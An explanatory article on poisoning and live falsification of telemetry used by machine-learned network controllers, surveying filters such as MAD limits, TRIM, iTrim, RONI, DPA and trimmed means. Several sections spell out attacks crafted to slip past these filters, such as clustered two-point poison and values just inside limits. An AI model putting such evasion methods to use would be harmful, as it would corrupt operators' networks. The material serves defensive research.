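# Data filtering and real-time validation against poisoned data in machine-learned network control

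## How learned models control networks, and how their data can be corrupted

Running a communication network involves choosing routes for traffic, dividing radio capacity among phones, and moving each phone from one base station to the next as its owner travels. These decisions must be updated continually because the load and quality of the network's links keep changing. In large networks, software called a controller does much of this work by reading the network's state and changing its settings. Engineers used to write the controller's rules by hand. Increasingly, a machine-learned model makes some or all of the decisions, using patterns learned from records of the network's past behavior.

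A learned network controller relies entirely on telemetry, the network's own measurements, such as byte counters, link status and the throughput each phone is getting. Someone who corrupts the telemetry can steer the controller without touching its code, and a broken counter can have the same effect by accident. To defend against this, an operator can filter stored data before training a model on it and validate live data before the running model acts on it. Both defences rely on a filter, a rule that accepts, removes or repairs data before a model uses it. A filter strict enough to catch much corruption will usually reject some good data as well.

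### The control loop in two kinds of network

A controller repeatedly measures the network, decides what to do, and acts, so later measurements reflect the controller's earlier actions. If a false reading leads to a bad decision, that decision changes the real network, and the next round of telemetry will record the changed state even if every reading is accurate. If the operator stores this telemetry for training, the error can also affect the next model.

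Wide-area networks (WANs), which join a cloud company's data centres across continents, run this loop slowly. Many use software-defined networking (SDN), in which one logically central controller sets routes for all the routers. *CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes one such controller at a large cloud operator. Its first input is a traffic-demand matrix *D*, whose entry *D<sub>ij</sub>* is the total rate of traffic that enters the network at router *i* and has to leave it at router *j*. Its second input is the topology, which records the links that exist and how much traffic each can carry. Capacity is recorded separately because a link is often a bundle of smaller links, and a partial cut reduces its capacity without taking it down. The controller uses these inputs to compute paths that fit the demand into the capacity, typically every few minutes.

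Both inputs are derived from other data. Operators commonly compute demand from readings at the end hosts, the servers that send the traffic. They assemble the topology from stored network models, maintenance records and the link status that routers report. Layers of software then aggregate this data before it reaches the controller, and the whole control system includes dozens of services and millions of lines of code. Krentsel and colleagues describe a conventional solver, not a learned model, that received a topology with capacity missing and found the best possible routes for that incorrect topology. A learned controller would depend on the same inputs, and might also have been trained on earlier incorrect ones.

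Mobile networks run the loop much faster. O-RAN is an open architecture for the radio access network (RAN), the part of a mobile network that connects phones to the operator's core. It splits the base station into a radio unit, a distributed unit and a centralised unit, which connect through standard interfaces and can come from different vendors. The main platform for fast control is the near-real-time RIC (RAN intelligent controller), whose loops take 10 milliseconds to 1 second. It hosts applications called xApps, which often come from third parties and may control the radio network. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that xApps mostly read key performance measurements (KPMs), which the distributed and centralised units send over an interface called E2. A separate controller runs loops longer than a second. It is part of the operator's management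 platform, the SMO (service management and orchestration). The SMO holds the historical data and has a view of the whole network, so operators usually train models there and deploy them elsewhere.

Traffic steering, the choice of which cell should serve which phone, shows how many programs a single decision can pass through. Dayaratne, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC*, lay out a typical chain:

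1. A monitoring xApp collects measurements from the base stations and writes them to a shared database.
2. A second xApp reads the records for one phone and its surrounding cells, and predicts the throughput the phone would get from its present cell and from each neighbour.
3. A third xApp watches the same database for phones that behave abnormally.
4. The steering xApp combines these outputs with policies from the slower controller and decides whether to move the phone.
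5. A last xApp sends the command back over E2.

When the phone moves, its measurements change and the chain starts again. A false number at the first step passes through to the last step without anyone checking it.

The learning method can increase exposure to corrupted data. *ML-Enabled Open RAN* (Kirana, Keyela and colleagues, 2026) reports wide use of reinforcement learning in O-RAN research, where a model improves by acting and observing a reward. If the reward comes from telemetry, as one would expect for a goal like throughput, a corrupted KPM distorts both the model's current decision and what it learns from that decision.

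### Attacks, faults and a muddle over names

Training-data poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from so that it behaves wrongly. *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025), by the security working group (WG11) of the O-RAN ALLIANCE, the industry body behind the architecture, grades poisoning by what the attacker knows. At the low end, the attacker needs only a compromised data source and knowledge of the model's inputs and outputs. At the high end, the attacker also knows the algorithm, its thresholds and its other settings, and can poison the data slowly enough to make detection very hard. The 2025 text is version 5. Version 9 followed in July 2026 and, according to the O-RAN ALLIANCE's *59 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2026* (2026), revises which assets some of the AI threats affect and accounts for the risk that remains after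 an operator meets the security requirements.

Live input manipulation corrupts the data a model receives while it runs, without changing the model itself. The attack lasts only as long as the attacker can keep altering inputs, whereas a poisoned model stays corrupted until someone retrains or replaces it.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons the training data so that the model learns a hidden behaviour that appears only when live data contains a chosen input pattern, called the trigger. Tests on ordinary data may not reveal this behaviour, and attackers have several families of methods for hiding the trigger.

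Bugs can also corrupt data without any attacker. Krentsel and colleagues describe one in a router's operating system that duplicated some telemetry messages. One copy in each pair, at random, showed that the interface had received zero packets. The control software treated the interfaces as faulty and removed them from the topology, which caused unnecessary congestion. Other bugs in the same network delayed reports or changed a field from text to a number. Incorrect inputs were the most common root cause of that operator's major outages.

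A filter for network control has to handle faults as well as attacks, because a zero from a buggy router looks just like a zero from an intruder. Their patterns differ, however. Faults may be frequent and crude, and they aren't designed to pass a check, while an attacker can choose values that look normal and alter several related measurements together. A filter tuned on random faults may therefore miss a careful attacker, and one built only for attacks may treat every software bug as an intrusion.

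The literature uses "poisoning" and "input manipulation" inconsistently. *KPI Poisoning* (Alimohammadi, Chatzimiltis and colleagues, 2025) studies the falsification of measurements that reach a running controller, which is live input manipulation. Other O-RAN papers use "KPM poisoning" in the same sense. (KPI, key performance indicator, is a slightly broader term than KPM.) The O-RAN ALLIANCE report does the reverse and lists control of the training data under "input manipulation attacks". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks on learned systems from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates poisoning from evasion, the general term for feeding a trained model inputs that make it err. The distinction matters in practice because cleaning the training set does not stop an attacker who alters live reports, and live checks do not repair a model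 that has already learned from bad data.

### Who can alter the data, and where

The data path starts with phones and radio units, which produce the raw radio measurements. A fake or compromised phone can send false measurements, though a single phone mostly affects decisions about itself. Dayaratne and colleagues also list jammers among the possible attackers. Jamming worsens the actual radio conditions, so uncompromised phones send accurate measurements that still push the controller toward the decisions the attacker wants.

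A base station's distributed and centralised units turn raw readings into KPMs, so whoever controls one of them can rewrite the figures for all the phones it serves. Alimohammadi and colleagues consider two ways to mount their attack. The attacker can compromise one of these units, or can intercept the E2 link between the base station and the controller and change reports in transit or inject new ones.

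The reports then go into the shared database, and the threat models differ on whether an attacker can tamper with them there. Alimohammadi and colleagues assume that the near-real-time RIC is fully trustworthy and that all tampering happens before the reports reach it. Dayaratne and colleagues assume a malicious xApp on the platform with permission to read and write the database. They consider this attack more plausible because it costs little compared with enrolling fake base stations or jamming, and they note that malicious apps get into phone app stores despite vetting. They also cite WG11's finding that the databases lacked authentication or authorisation. Their paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't measure how often such an xApp would get through.

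The disagreement affects where a filter should be placed. Alimohammadi and colleagues' filter tags each incoming message as benign or poisoned before any xApp receives it, so an xApp that overwrites a record afterwards bypasses the check. To cover both threats, an operator would have to check the values again as the controller reads them from the database, or restrict who can write to it.

The training store holds older data and gives an attacker more time. The O-RAN ALLIANCE report lists an insider who uses authorised access to alter training data or models in the SMO, and an adversary who deliberately mislabels training examples. The last point of access is the model's supplier. An operator may buy a finished model or adapt one trained elsewhere, and in either case inherits whatever the supplier's data contained. The report also lists backdoors that come through the supply chain and backdoors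 that survive adaptation to a new task.

In a wide-area network, an attacker could similarly corrupt data at the end hosts that measure demand, the routers that report link status, or the services that combine their reports. In the cases Krentsel and colleagues examined, all three produced wrong data with no attacker involved.

None of these works documents a data-corruption attack on an operator's live network. Krentsel and colleagues studied real outages, but these were caused by bugs. Alimohammadi and colleagues injected false values into data from an emulator, and the O-RAN ALLIANCE report lists possible threats. So there is field evidence for checking inputs for faults, but the argument for checking them for attacks still relies on reasoning and laboratory work.

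### What encryption and authentication stop

O-RAN's specifications, if followed, protect the links well. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's yearly security update (2026) lists IPsec, a standard set of protocols for securing network traffic, as the protection for E2. IPsec encrypts each packet and attaches a check value that only someone with the right key can compute. An outsider on the link then cannot read the reports, alter them unnoticed, pose as a base station, or replay old reports as new ones. Most other interfaces get similar protection from TLS, the protocol that also secures web traffic.

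This covers only one point of access, the link, and only where the operator has switched it on. Software also sometimes lags behind the specifications. Dayaratne and colleagues cite a demonstration that the platform component that manages the base stations' connections used unencrypted HTTP.

The larger gap is that encryption and signatures cannot show whether the data is correct. A check value proves only that a message came from a certain base station and that nobody changed it on the way. An attacker who has taken over the base station also has its keys, so the false reports arrive properly encrypted and signed. A phone's false measurement sent through an uncompromised base station passes the same checks, as does the zero from a router bug. Software signatures have the same limit. O-RAN requires vendors to sign applications and the SMO to verify the signatures, which establishes who made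 an xApp but not what its model will do when a trigger appears.

The standards body is evidently aware of the gap. According to the O-RAN ALLIANCE (2025), its requirements now call for the near-real-time RIC to validate inputs arriving over E2, and the 2026 update includes "data poisoning prevention" among its mandatory AI security categories. These are only headings, so operators still have to decide what counts as a valid measurement.

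### What a false report does to a simple controller

Alimohammadi and colleagues illustrate the harm with a toy rule for an xApp that allocates physical resource blocks, the units of frequency and time into which a base station divides its radio capacity. The xApp gives a phone one block for every *X* Mbps of combined upload and download throughput. If the measured throughput falls *Y* × *X* Mbps short of what the phone should get, the xApp adds *Y* blocks. If the phone is using fewer blocks than it holds, the xApp takes the spare ones away.

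Suppose *X* is 2 Mbps per block and a phone should get 20 Mbps, so it holds ten blocks. If an attacker changes its reported throughput from 20 to 12 Mbps, the apparent shortfall is 8 Mbps, and the xApp adds four blocks that the phone does not need. The base station may use more power, and if the cell is full, other phones lose capacity. If the attacker instead leaves the reported throughput unchanged but reports that the phone is using only three of its ten blocks, the xApp removes the other seven, and the phone drops to about 6 Mbps.

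If the false reports stop, the next accurate reading shows a shortfall of 14 Mbps and the rule restores the seven blocks. With a rule this simple, a single false report does damage for about one turn of the loop, and lasting harm requires sustained falsification. Sustained falsification gives a defender more evidence, and the detector that Alimohammadi and colleagues built, a neural network that reads runs of consecutive reports, performs better on longer runs. The false report in the second example is also inconsistent with the rest of the record, because 20 Mbps over three blocks is more than three times the rule's ratio. A model that later trains on these records does not recover as the rule does, because the false values stay in the store until someone removes them.

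The same paper ranks six uses of the near-real-time RIC by how much harm false measurements could do:

| Use | What false measurements could cause | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic steering | Wrong handovers, with many phones losing connection quality | High |
| Network energy saving | Cells switched off while phones still need them | High |
| Resource allocation by quality of service | Missed service targets; too few blocks for high-priority users | Moderate |
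| Guarantees for network slices (virtual networks sold to business customers) | Breach of the contracted service level | Moderate |
| Massive MIMO (steering beams from large antenna arrays) | Badly aimed beams and weaker signals | Moderate |
| Quality-of-experience optimisation | Poor performance in the particular applications that use the analysis | Low |

The ranking is the authors' judgement, not a measurement. Their emulation, with 50 devices and three base stations, tested whether a detector could spot false values, but not how those values would affect a controller. They also considered only ordinary mobile services, and accept that a vital application could make any of the six severe. The order is still a sensible first guess at where to check hardest, because the top two uses can cut off many phones at once, while the bottom one affects only users of certain applications.

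### Two ways for a filter to be wrong

A filter can let corrupted data through or reject good data. The table shows the four possible outcomes, with invented counts for one hour in a network. In this example, 50 phones each report once a second, 180 of the 180,000 reports are corrupted, and the filter is fairly good.

| | Report is corrupted | Report is good |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter flags it** | Caught: 178 | Wrongly rejected: 1,798 |
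| **Filter passes it** | Missed: 2 | Rightly accepted: 178,022 |

The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of corrupted items that the filter flags, here 178 out of 180, or about 99%. The false rejection rate, or false positive rate, is the share of good items that the filter flags, here 1,798 out of 179,820, or about 1%. "Corrupted" means wrong for any reason, so flagging the output of a buggy counter counts as a correct detection.

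Even with both of these respectable figures, only 9% of the flagged reports are corrupted, because good reports outnumber bad ones by about a thousand to one. Krentsel and colleagues therefore prioritize a low false rejection rate. Inputs in their setting are correct nearly all the time, and they judge that even a 1% rate would raise enough false alarms to make operators stop trusting the system.

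Rates from different papers are comparable only if they count the same thing. Krentsel and colleagues judge a whole demand matrix or topology, while Alimohammadi and colleagues judge short runs of a phone's records. A false-alarm rate of one per cent might mean a few false alarms a day for whole matrices or topologies, but could mean thousands an hour for runs of phone records in a busy network.

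An average false-rejection rate also doesn't show when the rejections happen. Operators told Krentsel and colleagues that hand-written plausibility checks sometimes discard inputs that are unusual but true, for instance when a disaster takes out many routers at once. A filter that rarely rejects valid inputs during a quiet year could still reject them during a disaster, when the controller most needs accurate data about changes in the network.

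## Filtering stored data before a model is trained

There is more time to filter stored records than to check live ones. A filter can run overnight, compare each record with millions of others, and train extra models to see how a group of records affects them. Most of the methods available today date from 2008 to 2020, and their inventors tested them mainly on e-mails, images and medical or financial records. Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks*, list four ways to filter poisoned data in O-RAN: removing outliers, comparing a record with its neighbours, comparing models trained on separate parts of the data, and checking against a clean set.

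### The order of work

An operator would go through six steps:

1. Record where each item came from, when, and which programs have changed it since.
2. Set aside a trusted reference set, meaning data collected under conditions the operator has reason to believe were free of tampering.
3. Score every other item for how suspicious it is.
4. Remove the items with the worst scores, reduce their weight in training, or repair them.
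5. Train the model on what remains.
6. Compare this model with one trained on everything, and look at what the filter rejected.

Ngo, Raveendranathan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum-Based Solutions for Security Enhancement in Open Radio Access Networks*, recommend signing training data and finished models with schemes that should withstand a future quantum computer, since models may stay in service for years. Signatures don't show that the values are correct, but they identify who supplied each record, which lets the operator estimate the contamination fraction, the share of the data set that the attacker controls. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, point out that the larger the share a contributor supplies, the more they can poison the data set. Their example is a data set for predicting doses of the blood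 thinner warfarin, for which 59 contributors each supplied 1.7% on average. Adding 2% poisoned data raised the median error of seven prediction models by 29%. Similarly, if 50 base stations supply equal numbers of training records, an attacker who has taken over three of them controls 6% of the data. This estimate is rough, but some filters need the contamination fraction as a setting.

The trusted reference set might come from test drives with the operator's own phones, or from data recorded at a site in the weeks after engineers audited it. It has to include busy hours and partial failures, or the filter will treat those conditions as anomalies. A filter is hard to tune without this set, because the usual method is to try several settings and keep whichever does best on held-out data. Müller and colleagues note that this method fails when the held-out data comes from the same poisoned pool.

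The fourth step needs a threshold. A simple one is to reject a fixed share of the items. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) set their filters to reject the worst 5% of each class. A filter like this also rejects 5% of a clean store. If an attacker adds three items to every hundred good ones, even a filter that ranks the items perfectly rejects about two good items along with the three bad ones. If the filter misses all the poison, the roughly five items it rejects are all good. Reducing an item's weight is gentler than rejecting it. For example, Huber regression penalises small errors by their square but large ones only in proportion to their size, so an odd record still counts in training but can't dominate it.

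The last step catches mistakes in the earlier ones. The operator should test both models on a part of the reference set that played no role in setting the threshold, then count the rejected items by base station, hour and load. If most of them come from one base station, that station may have a broken counter or an intruder. If most come from the evening of a football match, the filter is probably throwing away valid data about congestion.

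### Distance from a centre

The oldest kind of score is the distance between an item and the centre of the data. Suppose the store holds ten delay measurements from one link. Eight are good (10, 11, 9, 10, 12, 10, 9 and 11 ms), and an attacker has added two values of 30 ms. The mean of all ten is 14.2 ms and the standard deviation is 7.9 ms, so a limit of the mean plus three standard deviations is about 38 ms, and both poisoned values pass. The limit would have been about 13.2 ms if calculated from the eight good values alone. The outliers widen the limit that should have excluded them, an effect statisticians call masking.

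More extreme values wouldn't make the attack easier to catch. If a share *p* of the values all sit at one distant point, that point is at most √((1 − *p*)/*p*) standard deviations from the mean, however distant it is. For two values in ten, this limit is 2, so the rule would accept two delays of 30,000 ms just as it would accept two of 30 ms. With a cutoff of three standard deviations, the rule would accept any such cluster that makes up at least a tenth of the data.

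The median resists masking because it depends on the order of the values and hardly at all on the size of the extreme ones. The matching measure of spread is the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the values from their own median. The rule is to accept *x* if

|*x* − median| ≤ 3 × 1.4826 × MAD,

where the factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the data follows a bell curve. The ten delays have a median of 10.5 and a MAD of 1.0, so the filter accepts values from about 6.05 to 14.95 ms. It removes both 30s and keeps all eight good values. An attacker would need to control about half of the data to push these limits wherever they liked.

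But an attacker who knows the rule can report 14.9 ms twice. The median and the MAD stay the same, both values pass, and the mean of the data moves from 10.25 to 11.18 ms. The filter has reduced the error from 3.95 ms to 0.93 ms. The remaining error is the fraction of values that are poisoned times the distance between the poison and the good mean (0.2 × 4.65 ms), so an operator can calculate the worst case in advance. Limits calculated from a trusted reference set would do slightly better. With the eight good values as that set, the limits would be 5.55 and 14.45 ms, so 14.9 would fail but 14.4 would still pass. Both sets of limits would also reject a genuine delay of 16 ms during congestion.

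Real records contain many values at once, and their labels matter too. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied two filters for data that falls into two classes. In a network, the classes might be links that became congested and links that did not. Write *x* for a record's list of values, *y* for its class and μ<sub>*y*</sub> for the average record of that class:

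- The sphere filter rejects a record if its distance from its class average, ‖*x* − μ<sub>*y*</sub>‖, is too large. Koh and colleagues call the same filter L2.
- The slab filter measures distance only along the line that joins the two class averages, |(*x* − μ<sub>*y*</sub>) · (μ<sub>*y*</sub> − μ<sub>−*y*</sub>)|, because that is the direction in which poison can most easily confuse the classes.

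Both use ordinary averages, though medians would be more robust. Distance filters also need measurements scaled to comparable ranges, or a counter in the billions will outweigh a signal level in the tens. They can miss a record whose values are normal separately but impossible together, such as high throughput over very few resource blocks. They also weaken as the number of measurements grows, because each extra one gives the attacker another direction to move in without leaving the sphere.

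### Neighbours and shared patterns

A nearest-neighbour filter compares each record with the records closest to it rather than with the centre of the whole dataset. Koh and colleagues tested a version that rejects the records farthest from their fifth-nearest neighbours. A related version compares each record's label with the labels of the records whose inputs are most similar. This would expose a lightly loaded cell that someone has labelled as congested, provided that most of the similar records are labelled correctly.

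An attacker can easily exploit this weakness by placing a handful of poisoned records close together, so that they are one another's neighbours and each scores as normal. Koh and colleagues note that the attacker can evade a filter that deletes repeated records by adding a little random noise to each copy. A rule against near-duplicates would also remove large amounts of good telemetry, because a phone lying on a desk produces nearly the same record every second. A true record of a rare failure may have no close neighbours and so score as abnormal.

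Spectral methods use the fact that measurements tend to move together. When traffic rises, throughput, block use and queue lengths usually rise with it, so a few combined patterns can describe most records. The filter arranges the records as rows of a matrix and uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to find its *k* strongest patterns. With these patterns as the columns of a matrix *B*, a record's score is

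‖(*I* − *BB*<sup>T</sup>)*x*‖,

the part of the record that the patterns leave unexplained. The filter needs enough clean data for the patterns to reflect normal behaviour. Concentrated poison can become a pattern in its own right, after which the poisoned records score well. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, cite an early case from networking, in which Rubinstein and others showed how an attacker could inject traffic to mislead a detector of this general type, built to spot denial-of-service attacks.

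Spectral signatures and SEVER, two other methods in this family, score items along the direction of greatest variation instead of away from it, because poisoned items that share a purpose may line up in one direction and add to the variation there. The score is the squared length of an item's projection onto the direction of greatest variation, after subtracting the average. Spectral signatures applies it to a neural network's internal representation of each item, and SEVER applies it to gradients, the adjustments that each item would make to the model's parameters. Both methods miss poison that adds little variation in any one direction. In telemetry, the greatest variation may well come from the daily rise and fall of traffic, in which case careless use of either method would flag data from the busy hour.

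### How well a model fits each record

A filter can also train a model on everything and reject the records that it fits worst. This has the masking problem again, because the poison has already bent the model towards itself. TRIM, the method that Jagielski and colleagues proposed for linear regression, tries to get round this by alternating between the two jobs. It uses the residual, here the difference between the value in the record and the value the model predicts:

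1. Guess how many records are good. Call this number *n*.
2. Pick *n* records at random and fit a model to them.
3. Calculate the residual of every record, including those left out.
4. Keep the *n* records with the smallest residuals and fit the model again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the error stops changing.

Records can return to the set if a better model fits them. The procedure always ends, and in the tests it took no more than a few dozen rounds. Jagielski and colleagues also proved a bound on the error of the best possible solution. If α, the ratio of poisoned to good records, is below 1, then on some subset containing a fraction 1 − α of the good records, the model's mean squared error is at most 1/(1 − α) times the training loss of a model fitted to clean data alone. For α = 0.2, that factor is 1.25.

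TRIM may still stop at a suboptimal solution, and the guarantee does not cover a share α of the good records. For a network controller, those could be the records of overloads and failures, where a wrong prediction does the most harm.

TRIM still performed well in tests. Jagielski and colleagues used records of warfarin doses, loans and house prices, with poisoning rates of 4% to 20%. Their strongest attack changed each poisoned record step by step in the direction that most increased the model's error. On the house prices, it raised the error of ridge regression, a common linear method, by a factor of 60. With TRIM, the error was within 1% of the clean model's or lower. Older methods did badly, and in one case the error with Huber regression was 3.28 times higher than with no defence.

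In those tests, TRIM was given the number of poisoned records, which no operator would know. Müller and colleagues poisoned three data sets at a rate of 4% and ran TRIM with guesses of that rate from 0 to 10%. Low guesses left poison in the data, high guesses removed good records, and both increased the error on new data. Their fix, iTrim, starts from a guess of zero and raises it in steps, running TRIM each time and measuring how well the model fits the records TRIM keeps. The fit improves sharply while TRIM is still removing poison, then levels off. iTrim stops at the first guess where the change in fit drops below a threshold, which the team set at 0.001 with all values scaled between 0 and 1.

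On 26 data sets and seven kinds of model, iTrim did better than TRIM with a fixed guess of 14%. On the warfarin data, 2% of poison raised the median error from 8.49 to 11.07, and iTrim brought it back to 8.51. But the attack in these tests was a crude one that moved target values from near one end of the permitted range to the other, which in a network would mean labelling an idle cell as saturated. Removing such records improves the fit abruptly, so iTrim has an obvious place to stop. Poison with smaller errors might not produce such an abrupt change.

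Huber regression failed badly in the 2018 tests, but the crude attack barely affected it, raising its error only from 8.40 to 8.46. The data, poisoning rates and attacks all differed, so the two results don't conflict. The results suggest that an operator should distrust any ranking of filters based on a single attack.

### Harm to a held-out set

Reject on Negative Impact (RONI) trains one model with a given training item and one without it, tests both on held-out data, and discards the item if including it makes performance noticeably worse. The method comes from spam filtering, where an attacker can visibly damage the filter with one e-mail containing the whole dictionary.

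Most poisoned records have much smaller individual effects. When Jagielski and colleagues tested RONI against their attack on ridge regression, the error was 18% higher than with no defence. RONI also took nearly 16 seconds on the house-price data, compared with 0.02 seconds for TRIM. Their held-out sets had only 50 records and could contain poison, so a trusted reference set might improve the result.

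An operator with millions of records couldn't retrain for each one, but could test them in batches, such as all the records from one base station on one day. A batch has a bigger effect than a single record, and the origin data from the first step makes batches easy to form. However, rejecting a batch also discards its good records. Backdoor poison passes the test whether records are tested singly or in batches, because the held-out data doesn't contain the trigger.

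### Certified limits, and attacks designed around the filter

Passing tests against known attacks does not rule out a cleverer attack. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore calculated an upper limit on the damage from any attack on a given filter. They assumed a linear classifier, *n* clean records, and an attacker who adds a further ε*n* records. Only poison inside the region *F* that the filter accepts can have any effect. For a fixed model, the most harmful choice is to put all the poison at the one point in *F* that the model fits worst. This leads to the limit

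worst-case loss ≲ min<sub>θ</sub> [ average loss of θ on clean data + ε × (largest loss of θ anywhere in *F*) ],

where θ stands for the model's parameters. Their algorithm finds the worst point in *F* for the current model, adjusts the model towards fitting it, and repeats. The lowest value of the bracket along the way is the certificate. The points it collects also form a real attack, and the gap between the damage they do and the certificate shows how much slack the certificate has.

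The certificate depends on three main assumptions. The model must do about as well on new data as on its training data. The filter must not reject good records that matter. For the strongest results, the attacker must also have no influence over *F*, so the filter's centres and limits must come from clean data. Steinhardt and colleagues call a filter with the true centres an "oracle", because nobody has one in practice.

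Koh and colleagues approached the problem from the attacker's side a year later. They tested five filters (L2, slab, nearest-neighbour, SVD and rejection by loss) and built attacks meant to get past all of them. They proved that for two common linear classifiers, an attacker doesn't need many different poisoned points. If the filter accepts a convex region, meaning one without dents or holes, copies of just two points, one in each class, can produce any model that a more varied attack could. The copies also shield one another from the nearest-neighbour, SVD and loss filters. One of their three attacks finds the two points as follows:

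1. Start with one wrongly labelled point in each class.
2. Train the model on the clean data plus copies of the two points.
3. Estimate how the model's loss on test data would change if each point moved slightly.
4. Move each point in the direction that raises the loss.
5. If a point has left the region that the L2 and slab filters accept, bring it back to the nearest accepted position.
6. Return to step 2.

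The table combines the main results of the two papers. MNIST-1-7 contains handwritten ones and sevens, Dogfish photographs of dogs and fish, Enron spam and non-spam e-mails, and IMDB favourable and unfavourable reviews. The poison column gives ε, the ratio of poisoned to clean data, so 30% corresponds to a contamination fraction of 23%.

| Paper | Source of the filter's centres | Data | Poison added | Test error before | Test error after |
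|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt and colleagues | Clean data | MNIST-1-7 | 30% | 1% | At most 4% in tests; certified limit 7% |
| Steinhardt and colleagues | Clean data | Dogfish | 30% | 1% | At most 4% in tests; certified limit 10% |
| Steinhardt and colleagues | Clean data | IMDB | 3% | 12% | 23% |
| Steinhardt and colleagues | Poisoned data | MNIST-1-7 | 30% | 1% | 40% |
| Steinhardt and colleagues | Poisoned data | Dogfish | 30% | 1% | 22% |
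| Koh and colleagues | Poisoned data | MNIST-1-7 | 3% | 1% | No appreciable change |
| Koh and colleagues | Poisoned data | Dogfish | 3% | 1% | 8% |
| Koh and colleagues | Poisoned data | Enron | 3% | 3% | 24% |
| Koh and colleagues | Poisoned data | IMDB | 3% | 12% | 29% |

The assumption about *F* fails in practice. When Steinhardt and colleagues calculated the class centres from the poisoned data, the error on MNIST-1-7 at 30% poison rose from at most 4% to 40%. Their attack put almost all of the poison in one place, which moved one class's centre and so rotated the line between the two centres. The slab turned with the line and let in points well outside the original region. This is masking in many dimensions, and it is the best argument in this literature for a trusted reference set.

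The attacks of Koh and colleagues succeed instead because, on the e-mails and reviews, the region that the L2 and slab filters accept is already large enough for harmful points. At 3% poison the class averages barely move, and recalculating them during the attack gained only a few percentage points. Steinhardt and colleagues had found the same weakness on IMDB with an oracle filter, and attributed it to the very large number of irrelevant word counts. The later attacks therefore do not refute the certificates, and Koh and colleagues describe their results as consistent with them. Steinhardt and colleagues also illustrate their filters with stricter limits, set at the 70th percentile of the clean data, so each rule alone rejects 30% of good records, compared with 5% of all records in the later paper.

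Koh and colleagues also checked which filters helped. L2 was essential, because without it a poisoned point could lie arbitrarily far away. The slab filter reduced the error the attacker could cause by a few percentage points, as did the loss filter on the Enron e-mails. Removing the nearest-neighbour and SVD filters would have made no difference to the attack. Using stronger regularisation as an extra defence could make the attack more damaging. Regularisation limits how closely a model can fit its data, and a model that can't fit the poisoned points separately has to fit all the data less well.

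Both papers assume an attacker who knows the clean training data and the defender's method. This assumption favors the attacker, but keeping such details secret would not help much. Müller and colleagues built their attack from a separate sample of similar data, without knowing the model. Jagielski and colleagues found that attacks prepared on substitute data usually did about as much damage as attacks prepared on the real training set.

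The certificates don't fully apply to a network controller. They cover only added records, but an intruder in a base station or an insider with access to the training store can rewrite existing ones. They also require a convex loss, which has no local minimum worse than the global one, and this excludes neural networks. Calculating them requires the clean data that the defender lacks. Steinhardt and colleagues recommend the calculation for comparing filters at the design stage. An operator could make a similar comparison by adding simulated poison to the trusted reference set and recording which filters let it through.

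### Voting among models, and what it costs in energy

Another approach, proposed by Cretu and others in 2008, divides the data into slices of time, trains a small model of normal behaviour on each slice, and lets the models vote on which records look abnormal, instead of scoring each record against the whole store. Jagielski and colleagues explain that this assumes the attacker controls the data only during a limited period. A three-day intrusion then spoils a few models, which the others outvote, but an attacker who is present throughout spoils them all. The vote may also remove records of a real change that affects only a few slices, such as a new housing estate opening near a cell.

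In Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), the method in the 2026 energy study, the vote comes later, each time the system makes a decision. DPA splits the training data into *k* parts by a fixed calculation on each record's contents, trains a separate model on each part, and uses the models' most common answer. The poison stays in the data, but each added record can corrupt only one model. If 12 of 15 models give the right answer and three give the same wrong one, the attacker has to change five votes to win, which takes at least five poisoned records.

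Losada and colleagues tested DPA with ResNet-32, a neural network that classifies images, on the public CIFAR-10 set of 60,000 images. They used images instead of network data so that others could compare the results. They poisoned 5% to 40% of the training set to make the model misclassify chosen targets. With 15 parts, overall accuracy stayed around 80%. The attack succeeded on less than 1% of targets at poisoning rates up to 15%, but on 28% at a rate of 40%. Even the 5% rate would have put poison into almost every part, so the counting argument about five records does not explain the protection. Most of the models evidently withstood a moderate amount of poison, at least from this attack.

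They ran the tests on two desktop computers with software that records the power each process uses. Two comparisons came out of it:

- **Poisoning rate.** Raising it had no clear effect on energy use. That makes sense, because DPA trains on poisoned and good images alike.
- **Number of parts.** Splitting the data into 500 parts instead of 15 used over 200 watt-hours more, an increase of over 10%. The rise is small for 33 times as many models, presumably because each model trains on much less data. Accuracy dropped to about 50%.

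These figures suggest that the run with 15 parts used roughly 2 kilowatt-hours. Losada and colleagues don't report the energy used to train a single undefended model, so their study doesn't show how much the defence adds. They also measured only one method, and a filter such as RONI, which retrains repeatedly, could use far more energy. For a controller, the running time may matter more than the electricity. All the models must answer before each decision, and Losada and colleagues acknowledge that DPA would struggle to meet O-RAN's time limits. The models could instead vote on which records to remove from the training set, and a single model trained on the rest could then be deployed. This would avoid the delay because all the voting would happen before deployment.

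### When sites share model updates instead of records

There are no pooled records to filter when several operators, or several regions of one operator, train a shared model without exchanging their data. Each site trains on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to the model's parameters to a central server, which averages them. A corrupted site can send any changes, and the server cannot inspect the records behind them.

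The trimmed mean is a simple defence. For each parameter, the server sorts the values from all the sites, discards the *b* highest and the *b* lowest, and averages the rest. Suppose eight honest sites send changes of 0.10, 0.11, 0.09, 0.10, 0.12, 0.10, 0.09 and 0.11, and two corrupted sites send 0.30. The plain average is 0.142, against 0.1025 for the honest sites alone. With *b* = 2, the server discards both values of 0.30 and both of 0.09, and the average of the remaining six is 0.107.

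The method needs *b* to be at least the number of corrupted sites, which has to be guessed, and the total number of sites to be more than twice *b*. With a third corrupted site, one value of 0.30 would survive the trimming, and nothing would limit its size. Even with the right *b*, corrupted sites can still shift the result. The two corrupted sites could both send 0.12, the highest honest value, and the trimmed mean would again be 0.107. No test of that parameter could distinguish them from honest sites, and small shifts in every round of training can add up.

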